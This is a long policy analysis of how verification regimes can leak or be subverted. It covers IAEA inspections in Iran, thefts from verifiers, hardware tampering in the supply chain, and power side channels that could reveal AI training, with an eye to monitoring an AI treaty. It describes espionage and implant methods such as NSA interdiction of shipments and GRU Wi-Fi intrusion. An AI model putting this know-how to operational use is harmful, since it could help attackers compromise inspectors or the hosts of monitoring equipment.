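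The claim is possible, but Iran International's account mentions no photograph or technical description of a chip and does not name an inspector. A chip in a shoe could be a tracker or recorder, but it could also be an electronic stock tag from a shop. Independent experts could have quickly told which it was if Iran had given them a chip to examine.

### Documents and confidential reports

In June 2025, just before the war, Iranian media published documents that they said Iran's intelligence ministry had obtained from Israel. The outlets said the documents showed the IAEA giving Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists whom Israel later killed. This accusation is more serious than the one about the cameras, and harder to check because Iran chose which documents to publish and was the main source for the claim that they came from Israel.

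Even a genuine letter between Israel and the IAEA would not prove much, because Israel is a member of the agency, which uses intelligence from its members. Some of the agency's disputes with Iran involve material from an Iranian nuclear archive that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, obtained and Israel disclosed in 2018. To support the accusation, a document would have to show the agency giving Israel confidential information. A scientist's name would not be enough if Israel could have found it elsewhere. The UN Security Council, for example, had named some Iranian nuclear officials in its sanctions resolutions.

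After the strikes, Parliament again accused the agency of giving the United States and Israel intelligence that helped them attack nuclear facilities, key personnel and other sensitive sites.

Some information reached both countries without any leak. The agency sends its confidential reports on Iran to its member states, and journalists often see them within hours. The board made the report of September 7, 2021, public eight days later. It gives the number and type of centrifuge cascades (linked groups of machines) at Natanz and the level to which Iran was enriching uranium. A military planner could learn from it which plants mattered most.

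The agency also holds much more detailed information than it puts in these reports. Rauf (2025), a former head of verification and security policy at the agency, writes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that inspectors had routine access to structural and functional design information about Iran's declared facilities for 23 years. Israel could have obtained such records only if someone passed them on or broke into the agency's computers. *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, from the London defense institute RUSI, notes that the agency's staff and money come from member states with their own interests. UNSCOM's experience in Iraq shows that a government can exploit that kind of dependence, but it is not evidence that one did so in Iran.

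### Did the agency provide a pretext for war?

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month.

Iran says the agency's report and the resolution prepared the way for the attack. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the resolution and used it as a justification. RUSI doubts that the agency's inability to give assurances about Iran's program triggered the attack, because Israel cited its own intelligence. These accounts are compatible, since a government can decide to attack for its own reasons and then wait for a convenient moment. An operation on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the resolution can at most have affected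 the attack's timing and public justification.

The report gave weak grounds for war. In it, the agency said that Iran had failed to explain old nuclear material and equipment, but also that it had "no credible indication" of an ongoing, undeclared structured nuclear program. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the resolution, and a board of governments adopted it. RUSI grants that Iran's complaint about politics may have some merit against the board, but finds it unconvincing against the inspectors, who have raised concerns about Iran under several directors general.

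If the resolution served as a pretext, a conclusion that the agency had published harmed Iran, and better seals or safer cameras would not have prevented that.

### How honest inspection can help an attacker

Inspectors need to know where a plant's enrichment halls are, what machines they contain and how uranium moves between them. The same information would help an attacker choose which part of the plant to hit. Inspections after an attack could show how much damage it had done and whether repairs were under way. An attacker who obtained accurate inspection records could learn all this without a rigged camera or a dishonest inspector in the plant.

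By June 2025 the agency had verified 125 operating cascades, with more than 20,000 centrifuges, at Iran's three enrichment facilities. It also had an accurate count of Iran's tagged uranium cylinders, sorted by quantity and enrichment level. According to Rauf, the strikes damaged all three facilities and a centrifuge manufacturing plant, and destroyed sites where Iran processed uranium.

The nuclear sites attacked in Iran were declared and were obvious targets, so an attacker would have chosen them with or without inspection records. Israel also struck important non-nuclear sites across Iran, which the IAEA is unlikely to have known much about, so it must have had other good sources of intelligence. Those sources may well have been enough for the nuclear sites too. They don't rule out a leak of inspection records, because a planner with good intelligence would still want to check it against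 an inspector's floor plan.

Better evidence would be an attack on something only Iran and the inspectors knew about, or a target file that included the agency's records. A confession or a convincing leak investigation could also settle the question. Apart from the disputed documents, Iran has not published any such evidence, and Israel and the United States have no reason to reveal how they chose their targets. The agency can describe how it protects its data but cannot prove that nobody has ever copied a file.

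RUSI warns that the strikes may convince other states that openness helps their enemies find targets. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has asked what guarantee there is against another attack even if Iran cooperates, which RUSI calls an "entirely reasonable" question. The IAEA cannot give that guarantee because it has no power to stop a war. RUSI also points out that Iran had been limiting inspectors' access for years, so the agency could not give assurances that Iran's program was peaceful.

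### Two wars and a closed door

In early July 2025, Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The law requires Iran's Supreme National Security Council to approve inspections, and Iran wants assurances that its nuclear sites and scientists will be safe. The agency withdrew the inspectors who had been in Iran when the strikes began.

In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an arrangement in Cairo for resuming inspections. Later that month the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended came back into force, after Britain, France and Germany triggered their return. Iran again suspended cooperation, except at the Bushehr nuclear power plant and a research reactor in Tehran.

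Another war followed in early 2026 and was still unresolved on September 9, when the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time since 2006. CNN's *Cameras disabled, inspectors blocked* (2026) reports that 23 members voted in favor and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can veto any action by the Security Council.

CNN's account supports the view that Iran has used security as an excuse. It describes years of disabled cameras, invasive searches and blocked access, and quotes a former US diplomat who says Iran gave explanations that were "laughably not true". Alvira argues that Iran has used the attacks as a pretext for not answering long-standing questions. CNN's sources also say the agency sometimes played down problems to avoid a confrontation with Iran, which weakens the claim that it works for Iran's enemies.

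In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) adds that Iran still professed a "firm commitment" to resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allowed. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The IAEA replied that the lack of information was a proliferation concern and urged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" to let inspectors return.

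Iran also complained about a US reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program and stressed that the agency must keep its work confidential. This worry is reasonable regardless of Iran's other accusations, because the reward gives anyone with access to inspection data a reason to sell it. The reward also suggests that the US government still lacks information it wants.

Iran's case for secrecy is strongest for things it can move. Its large enrichment plants are fixed in place, and their locations have been public for years. Its enriched uranium is easier to move. Before the strikes, Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, which Rauf estimates could fit in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a meter long. As the attacks began, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials and would explain them later.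 The agency has not been able to verify the stockpile since.

If Iran told inspectors where the uranium cylinders were, anyone who obtained that information would know where to strike. A camera in the store could add to the risk by confirming that the cylinders had not moved. But as long as Iran keeps the location secret, the agency cannot tell whether Iran is protecting the uranium from another attack or keeping it for a bomb.

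## How safe are inspection data once they leave the facility?

How safely Iran can tell inspectors where its uranium is depends partly on how well the IAEA keeps secrets. Hackers stole data from one of the agency's servers in 2012, and the agency says Iran obtained highly confidential IAEA documents. But nobody has publicly shown that anyone has stolen camera recordings or other raw data from a monitored plant, and no theft from a verification body is known to have involved breaking encryption.

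### Who can read a record

The IAEA's newer cameras encrypt their pictures, so very few people can view them at first. Someone who steals the memory card can't view the pictures without the key. The host's staff can't view them either, although they can walk over and see whatever is in front of the lens.

At IAEA headquarters in Vienna, somebody has to decrypt the picture to compare it with what the operator declared. The inspectors and analysts who work on the inspected country can then view it. The agency had 125 inspectors in its Iran office at the end of 2024, by Iran's count in the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025). The people who run the agency's computers and backups may also have access, depending on how the agency has set up its systems.

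Analysts condense months of pictures and measurements into findings, and the director general includes some of these in confidential reports, which often leak to the press. The reports contain much less detail than the pictures, so an attacker who wants to know where a crane stops or which door the staff use needs the analysts' files. The harm to the host therefore depends on which records the thief takes.

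### An old server in Vienna

In November 2012 a group calling itself Parastoo published the contact details of more than 100 scientists associated with the IAEA, according to DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012). The group wanted the scientists to demand an investigation of Israel's nuclear program. Space Daily reported that the group also said it had taken a "total backup".

The stolen data came from an old server that the IAEA had shut down some time before. A spokeswoman said that experts had been working on a "possible vulnerability" in it before the theft, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012). Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012) adds that the data were still there because nobody had wiped the server.

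Yukiya Amano, then director general, said the theft had happened several months earlier. He was "confident" that the hackers had not taken safeguards information (the records of inspections) but admitted that the agency didn't know everything about the incident, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers didn't steal sensitive nuclear information*. Parastoo later claimed to have confidential information and access to a newer server. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar quoted in The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have 'Confidential' IAEA Information*, thought the data concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy and said the people on the list had nothing to do with safeguards. He was probably right, since a group that wanted publicity had good reason to publish any inspection files it had.

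Nobody publicly established who was behind Parastoo. The Farsi name and the demands about Israel pointed toward Iran, but anyone could have chosen them.

### A rental car in The Hague

The evidence is much better for the Russian attempt against the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the chemical weapons ban. On April 13, 2018, Dutch military intelligence stopped four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, beside the OPCW's headquarters. The trunk of their rental car contained equipment for breaking into the OPCW's Wi-Fi.

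The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* describes how the officers allegedly worked. Officers in Russia first sent fake emails to collect passwords. If that failed, or the passwords didn't open the right files, a team traveled to the target and got in through a wireless network its staff used, often in a hotel. The team then gave colleagues in Russia access.

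The Dutch said that the officers in The Hague got nothing and did not breach the OPCW's security. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that the four had arrived on diplomatic passports with almost identical serial numbers. Data on the equipment they left behind showed that it had been used at a Swiss hotel on the dates when hackers broke into the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official staying there. The United States charged seven GRU officers, including these four, but no court has tested the charges.

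The OPCW was then investigating the poisoning in England of Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer. Dutch officials said it was unclear whether the operation was connected to the case, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'*. But the officers allegedly planned to go on to a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland, that was analyzing the nerve agent. A verifier that sends samples to outside laboratories relies on their security as well as its own.

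The same group allegedly had much more success against the anti-doping bodies, which monitor athletes roughly as the OPCW monitors chemical plants. In 2016, after an investigation exposed Russia's state-run doping program, the officers captured an Olympic official's password in Rio de Janeiro and used it to enter an account in the World Anti-Doping Agency's database. In this and other break-ins, they took laboratory results and medical records. They altered some of the documents, then published private or medical information about some 250 athletes from almost 30 countries.

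Russia's quarrel with the inspectors exposed athletes from many other countries. A host state could likewise lose its secrets if someone broke into the verifier's files to fight an unrelated case. If someone released doctored records, the verifier might also have to publish the genuine ones to refute them.

### The IAEA papers in Tehran

Some of the stolen papers did concern inspections. Norman and Rasmussen (2022) reported in *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* that Iranian officials obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006 through what they called "intelligence methods." The officials wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to respond, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors came.

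David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, told The Wall Street Journal that the advantage was that Iran could admit what the agency already knew or would soon discover and concentrate on hiding the rest.

In May 2022, Israel's prime minister accused Iran of stealing documents from the IAEA and put eight files online, according to AFP's *Israel accuses Iran of stealing documents from UN nuclear watchdog* (2022). The files came from the nuclear archive that the Mossad had obtained, and Israel had an obvious interest in publicizing them. In May 2025, the IAEA told member states that it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had collected and analyzed highly confidential agency documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) points out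 that these included questions inspectors were planning to ask. The agency did not explain how Iran had obtained the documents.

Iran called the accusation slanderous and said the agency had offered no proof. Grossi said only that the matter dated back "a few years". The IAEA has a full copy of the archive, so its finding may rest on some of the same papers and may not independently confirm Israel's claim. Still, the agency would have known whether the documents were its own.

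In this case Iran stole the agency's working papers, but other states also have good intelligence services. The theft makes Iran's complaint that its enemies did the same more plausible, but does not prove it.

### What the confidentiality rules can do

The IAEA's statute forbids staff to disclose confidential information or take instructions from governments. Under its standard safeguards agreement, the agency may give specific information about a state only to its board and to staff who need it for their work. The additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider access, also requires procedures for handling breaches of confidentiality.

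The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality, and the OPCW classifies information as restricted, protected or highly protected. Each job description specifies what the employee may see. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them until five years after they leave, and a state gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about activities on its territory. The director-general can discipline staff who break the rules and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. But the annex frees the OPCW from liability for its employees' breaches, so a host that loses a trade secret this way can't claim compensation from the organization.

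An intelligence service that steals an official's password can read everything the official could, including classified data. Limits on access help. The Russians obtained some athletes' records through the Olympic official's account, but they did not compromise the wider anti-doping database.

Penalties are weakest against an employee on loan from a government. If the employee leaks to that government and the organization finds out, the employee can go home and work for the government that benefited from the leak. The Netherlands or Austria could prosecute someone who was still in the country, but would have trouble getting back someone who had left.

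A host can also refuse particular inspectors. Iran withdrew its approval of some inspectors from Britain, France and Germany, arguing that it could not reasonably be expected to trust them fully. The IAEA complained that losing experienced inspectors weakened its work. The move also gave Iran only limited protection, because inspectors barred from the country may still be able to read the files on Iran in Vienna.

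The most useful rules limit how much information leaves the facility. The chemical weapons annex requires inspectors to remove as little confidential information as they can. It also allows photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one facility to stay there under lock and key. The IAEA's standard agreement lets a state ask inspectors to study especially sensitive design information on the state's premises.

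### What encryption leaves open

Encryption protects data on a lost memory card, a discarded disk or a tapped line if the key is stored elsewhere. It protects much less against someone who has an authorized user's password.

Encryption that works today may not protect inspection data for long enough. A thief who copies the encrypted data can keep it until someone leaks the key or finds a way to break the encryption method. The verifier can re-encrypt its own copy with a stronger method, but this doesn't protect the stolen copy.

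The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until someone can break it. If x + y is greater than z, some data will become readable while they still need to be secret. For example, if a plant's floor plan must stay secret for 30 years and the verifier needs five years to change its systems, the encryption has to last 35 years, because the verifier may still be encrypting new plans with it in the fifth year. The location of a uranium cylinder is easier to protect, since the host can move the cylinder.

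Experts' confidence in a cryptographic method may not hold for thirty-five years. HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its models, working with a researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For a method with 128 bits of strength, an attacker would need about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

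Nobody had deployed HAWK, and breaking it would not have revealed any pictures, because signatures don't hide data. They let the verifier check who produced a record and whether anyone has changed it. If an inspectorate used a broken signature scheme, someone could forge pictures, which is mainly a danger to the verifier. The attack matters to the host because it shows that careful reviewers can miss a serious weakness for years. It is weaker evidence of hidden flaws in the older ciphers that protect most stored data, since cryptographers have been attacking some of those for decades.

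### Who should keep the records

Keeping all inspection data in one archive run by the verifier prevents the host from destroying evidence, but one break-in may expose many states' data. A thief would have to break into each host's records separately if hosts kept their own, but the verifier would then have to ask the host for evidence.

Iran has shown that a verifier can lose access to monitoring data. It first withheld the camera recordings and later removed the equipment added under the 2015 deal. The IAEA said that by May 2025 it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production and enriched uranium stocks, meaning it no longer had an unbroken record from which to account for them. Iran argues that the extra monitoring was voluntary and that it kept it up for a year without getting anything in return.

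For AI data centers, the stored records might include training data and users' prompts, some of them medical or secret. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk, such as letting the owners of the data keep their own logs or deleting records after a few days if the checks find nothing wrong. The host could also keep only a small sample, which the verifier would choose at random from hash commitments without seeing the records. But if the host learns the verifier's choice while the computation is still running, it may be able to change what it does.

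If a host deletes records quickly, they may no longer exist when a whistleblower comes forward months after a violation. Storage is cheap enough that a host could keep most records for longer. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing a byte for a month costs about $0.000000000004, while processing it with a large AI model costs about $0.00000002, several thousand times as much.

A hash commitment lets the verifier detect an altered record but can't restore a missing one. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation. That approach seems reasonable when a host simply refuses, but it is harder to apply after an attack like the one at Karaj, because the host can blame the saboteur for the loss and may be right. A third state that wanted the treaty to fail could also destroy the records to make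 the host look guilty.

A monitoring device could encrypt each record by combining it with a random string of the same length, used only once. The verifier would keep the result and the host would keep the string. Neither half reveals the contents without the other, however powerful computers become. But the host could make the record unreadable by destroying the string, so the verifier would want a duplicate of the string kept elsewhere, perhaps in a neutral country. The host would have to trust that country not to give the duplicate to the verifier.

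Seal records that show when someone opened a container can go to a central archive, because they usually reveal little and the verifier badly needs them. There is a stronger case for keeping floor plans and users' prompts with the host.

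## Could equipment be rigged before it arrives?

Storing inspection records carefully does not help a host if someone has rigged the device that makes them. The US National Security Agency has intercepted network hardware on its way to buyers and altered it, and Israel sold Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, pagers with explosives hidden inside. The evidence that Israel also planted explosives in parts for Iran's nuclear program is weaker. China offered no evidence when it questioned Nvidia about a possible backdoor (a hidden way in) in the company's H20 AI chip.

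None of these cases involved treaty equipment. A host knows that a monitoring device may come from a rival and can examine it before use, which Hezbollah had much less reason to do with its pagers.

### Where someone could alter a device

A weakness planted in the design is in every unit, so comparing two units won't reveal it. If someone does find it, the designer can call it a mistake. A rigged component can end up in almost as many units, and the company that assembles the device may not know about it.

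Someone can build a special batch for one customer during assembly, or open a parcel and alter a single unit during shipping. A host is more likely to notice these changes if it can get a clean unit for comparison.

Repairs and software updates come after the host has finished its checks. A technician may fit a replacement part that the host has never examined. An update can change what a device does without anyone touching the hardware, and a later update could remove the evidence. But if the host refuses all updates, known flaws stay unfixed, including those that outsiders could exploit.

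Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that data center servers are swapped constantly, often by local contractors on short-term jobs. Someone with regular access could replace a component with one that sends information elsewhere. Shah and Feldman are writing about commercial data centers where rival companies rent neighboring racks, and they cite no case of such tampering.

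### Network equipment intercepted in transit

The best evidence of tampering during shipping comes from the NSA, which did it. The agency's internal newsletter article *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010) explains that the NSA intercepted servers, routers and other devices on their way to its targets. Staff took the packages to a secret location and installed beacons, which are implants that contact the agency once the device is running, then repacked the devices and sent them on.

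Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the article, and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published it in a book in May 2014 (Engadget, 2014). The article calls these "some of the most productive operations" of the unit responsible, because they put access points into networks that were hard to enter. In one case, a beacon made contact after several months, and the NSA used it to exploit the device further and survey the network. A host that found only a beacon might therefore not know what the attacker planned to do with it.

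The author was writing for colleagues and had no obvious reason to invent the practice. But the article doesn't identify the customers or give the number of devices the NSA altered. A photograph in Greenwald's book shows a box with the logo of Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. Cisco said that it did not work with any government to weaken its products and that the book gave no information about specific Cisco products, according to TechRadar's *If the US government tapped Cisco routers*. The denial is compatible with the leak, since the NSA would not have needed Cisco's help to open a shipment.

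The NSA also had a way to alter routers after delivery. *HEADWATER* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces a leaked catalogue entry for an implant that agency staff would send to certain Huawei routers over the internet and install through the upgrade function. The entry doesn't show that anyone used the implant.

### The pagers in Lebanon

On September 17, 2024, Hezbollah members' pagers exploded across Lebanon and in parts of Syria. Hezbollah's radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 42 people and wounded thousands, according to ABC News' *Israel supplied Iran with centrifuge platforms containing explosives, top official acknowledges*.

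Israel's responsibility is well established. The day after the pagers exploded, Michigan Public (2024) reported that a US official said Israel had told Washington it carried out the attack. In November, a spokesman for Israel's prime minister confirmed that the prime minister had approved the operation. Former agents then described it on American television (Superville, *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work*, 2024).

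The supply chain details rest more on anonymous sources. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said that a Budapest firm called BAC Consulting had made them. Three intelligence officers said that BAC was an Israeli front and that Israel had set up at least two other shell companies, according to The Irish Times (2024). BAC made ordinary pagers for other customers and produced Hezbollah's separately. If the officers are right, Israel didn't need to intercept a shipment because its own front company made the pagers.

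Hezbollah had more than half a year to find the explosives in the pagers, which arrived in Lebanon at the start of 2024. It reportedly had the radios for years. A Lebanese source said the detonator in the pagers would not show up on an X-ray, according to Dawn's *How Israel's bulky pager caught Hezbollah unaware* (2024). The agents had also put fake advertisements on YouTube in case a buyer looked up the product.

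### The centrifuge platforms

In January 2025 Mohammad Javad Zarif, then an Iranian vice president, said that Iran's atomic energy organization had bought a centrifuge platform in which Israel had installed explosives. He blamed sanctions, which force Iran to buy through several dealers instead of directly from a factory. He said Israel could install anything if it could infiltrate one dealer.

An Israeli television program had made a similar claim in 2021, saying that a saboteur had supplied Iran with the marble base for its centrifuges, with a large quantity of explosives inside. On the program, Yossi Cohen, the departing head of the Mossad, came close to acknowledging that his agency had attacked the Natanz enrichment plant in July 2020 and April 2021.

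The story is more credible because it comes from two enemies, but both had a motive to tell it. The story made the Mossad look skillful, and Zarif wanted to show a discontented public how sanctions were hurting Iran. ABC News mentions no photograph or recovered part, and Zarif didn't say when Iran bought the platform or whether it exploded.

It is also unclear which attack the story concerns. ABC News connects Zarif's remark to April 2021. But The Intercept (2021) reported that explosives had apparently knocked out the plant's main power distribution equipment, and USIP, a research institute founded by the US Congress, also says the explosion destroyed the power supply. A bomb under a centrifuge doesn't fit that description well. The story might fit the July 2020 explosion, which wrecked a centrifuge assembly plant, or Iran may have found the explosives before they went off.

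### The H20 and the proposals to track chips

The supplier in the AI chip dispute is publicly known to be Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with US limits on exports to China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator called the company in to explain alleged backdoors in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

Neither Nvidia's denial nor China's doubts are good evidence of whether the H20 has a backdoor. Nvidia would have denied it either way, and China had a reason to raise doubts because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Examining the H20 might not settle the question either, because some changes to a chip are extremely hard to detect.

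China's suspicion had some basis in what American politicians were proposing. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) describes the Chip Security Act, which eight members of Congress introduced that May. Before exporting chips, chipmakers would have had to include technology for verifying their location. One sponsor, the physicist Bill Foster, had already told Reuters that much of this technology was built into Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. Foster also wanted to prevent chips from starting up unless they were properly licensed.

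A location check need not reveal much. In one proposed method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. This may be enough to show that the chip is not in China, without revealing anything about the model running on it.

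A lock that stops chips from starting without a license would be much more dangerous to a host, because whoever controlled the licenses could shut down a data center. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also enforce an agreement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law but was close to passing. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced it and two other chip bills earlier in the year (The Straits Times, *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access*, 2026). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for adding the chip measures to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose agreement was needed (Faisal,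 *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). According to Faisal, the act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, but he doesn't mention any lock that would prevent the chips from starting.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On November 30 Nvidia took a partial step on its own initiative, saying it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Faisal says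 the software can track processors for US government audits.

China became wary of Nvidia's chips when it merely suspected that they contained tracking, according to Tom's Hardware. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). But one of the other bills would bar sales of the most advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, so many of the tracked chips would run in other countries, such as Malaysia. Those countries' governments would be hosting an American monitoring system with no treaty right to examine it.

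### How treaty equipment differs

The H20 dispute is most relevant to proposals to verify an AI treaty through features built into AI chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of that approach, and say insecure chips may have to be replaced. They think designers could optimize separate taps and sensors for security, and that both sides could vet the taps.

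A host that already runs a rival's AI chips has accepted a large supply-chain risk. A simple power meter adds little to that risk, but a tap on the internal network could add much more. The United States has similar worries about Chinese hardware. Its Commerce Department drafted a rule to restrict sales of Chinese equipment for US data centers, but the Trump administration shelved it in early 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing, according to Shah and Feldman.

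Treaty equipment should be harder to rig than Hezbollah's pagers were if the host has the right to examine it. The host can ask for the design, take sample units apart and refuse a device it doesn't understand. It can also buy openly, whereas sanctions forced Iran to use dealers, and a militia can't easily ask to visit the factory. A treaty could require staff from both sides to escort devices directly from the factory. Iraq had none of these protections when it hosted UNSCOM's cameras.

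In some respects, the attacker has an easier job than Israel had with Hezbollah's pagers. Israel had to persuade Hezbollah to buy them, whereas a treaty obliges the host to accept the verifier's equipment. The treaty may also specify where each device will go, so an attacker can prepare an implant for a particular room. The device may stay there for years while the machines around it become more valuable.

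The equipment will also need maintenance. At the IAEA's three-month interval for offline cameras, technicians would visit a device about 40 times in ten years. A host that examined the device only on arrival would miss any changes made during those visits. The host could do the repairs itself, but then the verifier would worry about what the host had changed. Replacing the whole device with one that has passed the same checks would avoid some of these problems but cost more.

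### What the saboteur would lose

The NSA and Israel had less to lose from being caught than a treaty verifier would. A customer who found a beacon in a router could not easily tell who had put it there. Israel had no agreement with Hezbollah to protect, and detonating the pagers would reveal the tampering anyway.

A host that found an implant in a treaty device would immediately suspect the verifier and could show the hardware to others. It would probably remove the verifier's other devices and might leave the treaty. If other hosts used the same type of device, they would open theirs too. The verifier would lose its view of the host's facilities and the treaty's limits on the host. In an AI agreement, this could leave a rival free to train the models the verifier most wanted to prevent.

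But the verifier might avoid some of the blame by pointing to a supplier or a third state. It could even accuse the host of planting the implant to get out of the treaty, and sometimes this might be true. The earlier calculation assumed that a verifier always suffers its full loss, L, when the host finds the implant. If the host can convince others only a fraction a of the time, the expected loss from discovery is aL, and the host deters the implant only if its chance of finding it exceeds G/(G + aL). If the loss is nine times the gain and people believe the host only one time in four, the threshold rises from 10% to 31%.

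Even a state that is not preparing for war might accept the consequences of rigging equipment if it expected the treaty to lapse soon, or if disabling a particular facility would set its rival back by years. A verifier that depends on the treaty for its own security would need a much stronger reason, since it would be risking years of information for one operation.

A state outside the treaty may lose nothing if its tampering is discovered. Israel, for example, was not a party to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and opposed it. If a state in that position rigged an inspector's camera and the discovery wrecked the agreement, it might count that as a success. Its L would then be negative, and even certain discovery would not deter it.

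The host can't rely on deterrence against such a state, so it needs to control the factory and the shipment. An honest verifier has good reason to help, because the host would blame it first if someone else rigged a device.

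## What could power meters and network taps reveal about an AI model?

Even a power meter that hasn't been tampered with can show when a data center is training a model and roughly how much computing the training takes. In laboratories, researchers have also used power readings to identify a model's design from a short list, but they have not shown they can recover a large model's weights that way. A tap on the internal network is more dangerous because the weights may pass through it.

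Power use and traffic patterns are side channels, meaning they unintentionally reveal information about what a machine is doing. They matter to a host because checking that a monitoring device is genuine doesn't remove them.

### Why computing shows in power use

A chip contains billions of transistors, tiny switches that use energy when they turn on or off. Sanjaya, Jayasena and Mishra (2025), in *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures*, give the formula for this part of a chip's power use:

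P = αCV²f

Here α is the fraction of the time that the transistors are switching, C is the capacitance they charge, V is the voltage and f is the switching frequency. Some calculations switch the transistors more often than others, so they draw more current. A little current also leaks through transistors that aren't switching, which adds a background to every reading.

To train a model, a chip repeatedly runs a batch of data through it, works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and adjusts the weights. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current of an Nvidia H200, a data center AI chip, and found that the weight adjustment was the most distinctive sign of training. The weights don't change when a model is only answering questions. Memory speed probably limits the adjustment step, so the chip draws less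 power than during the heavy arithmetic before it.

A large training run adds a much bigger, regular swing in power draw. Thousands of chips compute their shares of a step, stop to combine the results, and start again. According to *EasyRider* (2026), an Nvidia H100's power draw falls by 80% within milliseconds when it stops computing to communicate. A job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, put the computing phase at 55% to 80% of each cycle.

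In training, no chip can begin the next step until all of them have finished the current one, so their power draw rises and falls together, as *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains. The rhythm of a training run may therefore be visible on a whole building's meter, whereas the swings from chips doing unrelated work would mostly cancel out.

### From the building down to the chip

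Even a slow building meter, reporting perhaps once an hour, shows the size of the facility's load, how fast it is growing, and when a long run starts and stops. Someone who sees the readings and knows the type of chip can estimate the number of chips by dividing the load by the power each one draws. In *EasyRider*'s example, 35 megawatts at 700 watts per chip gives 50,000 chips, although a real reading would also include cooling and other equipment.

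This gives an estimate of the total computing. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's rated maximum, 50,000 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. That total doesn't reveal the model's size. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data, so the same total would fit a model with a trillion weights and 26 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion weights and 130 trillion tokens.

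A somewhat faster building meter could detect the repeating power cycle of a training run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a facility where this cycle repeats about once a second. They found that the meter had to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the meter measures the cycle at about the same point every time, so the readings look almost flat.

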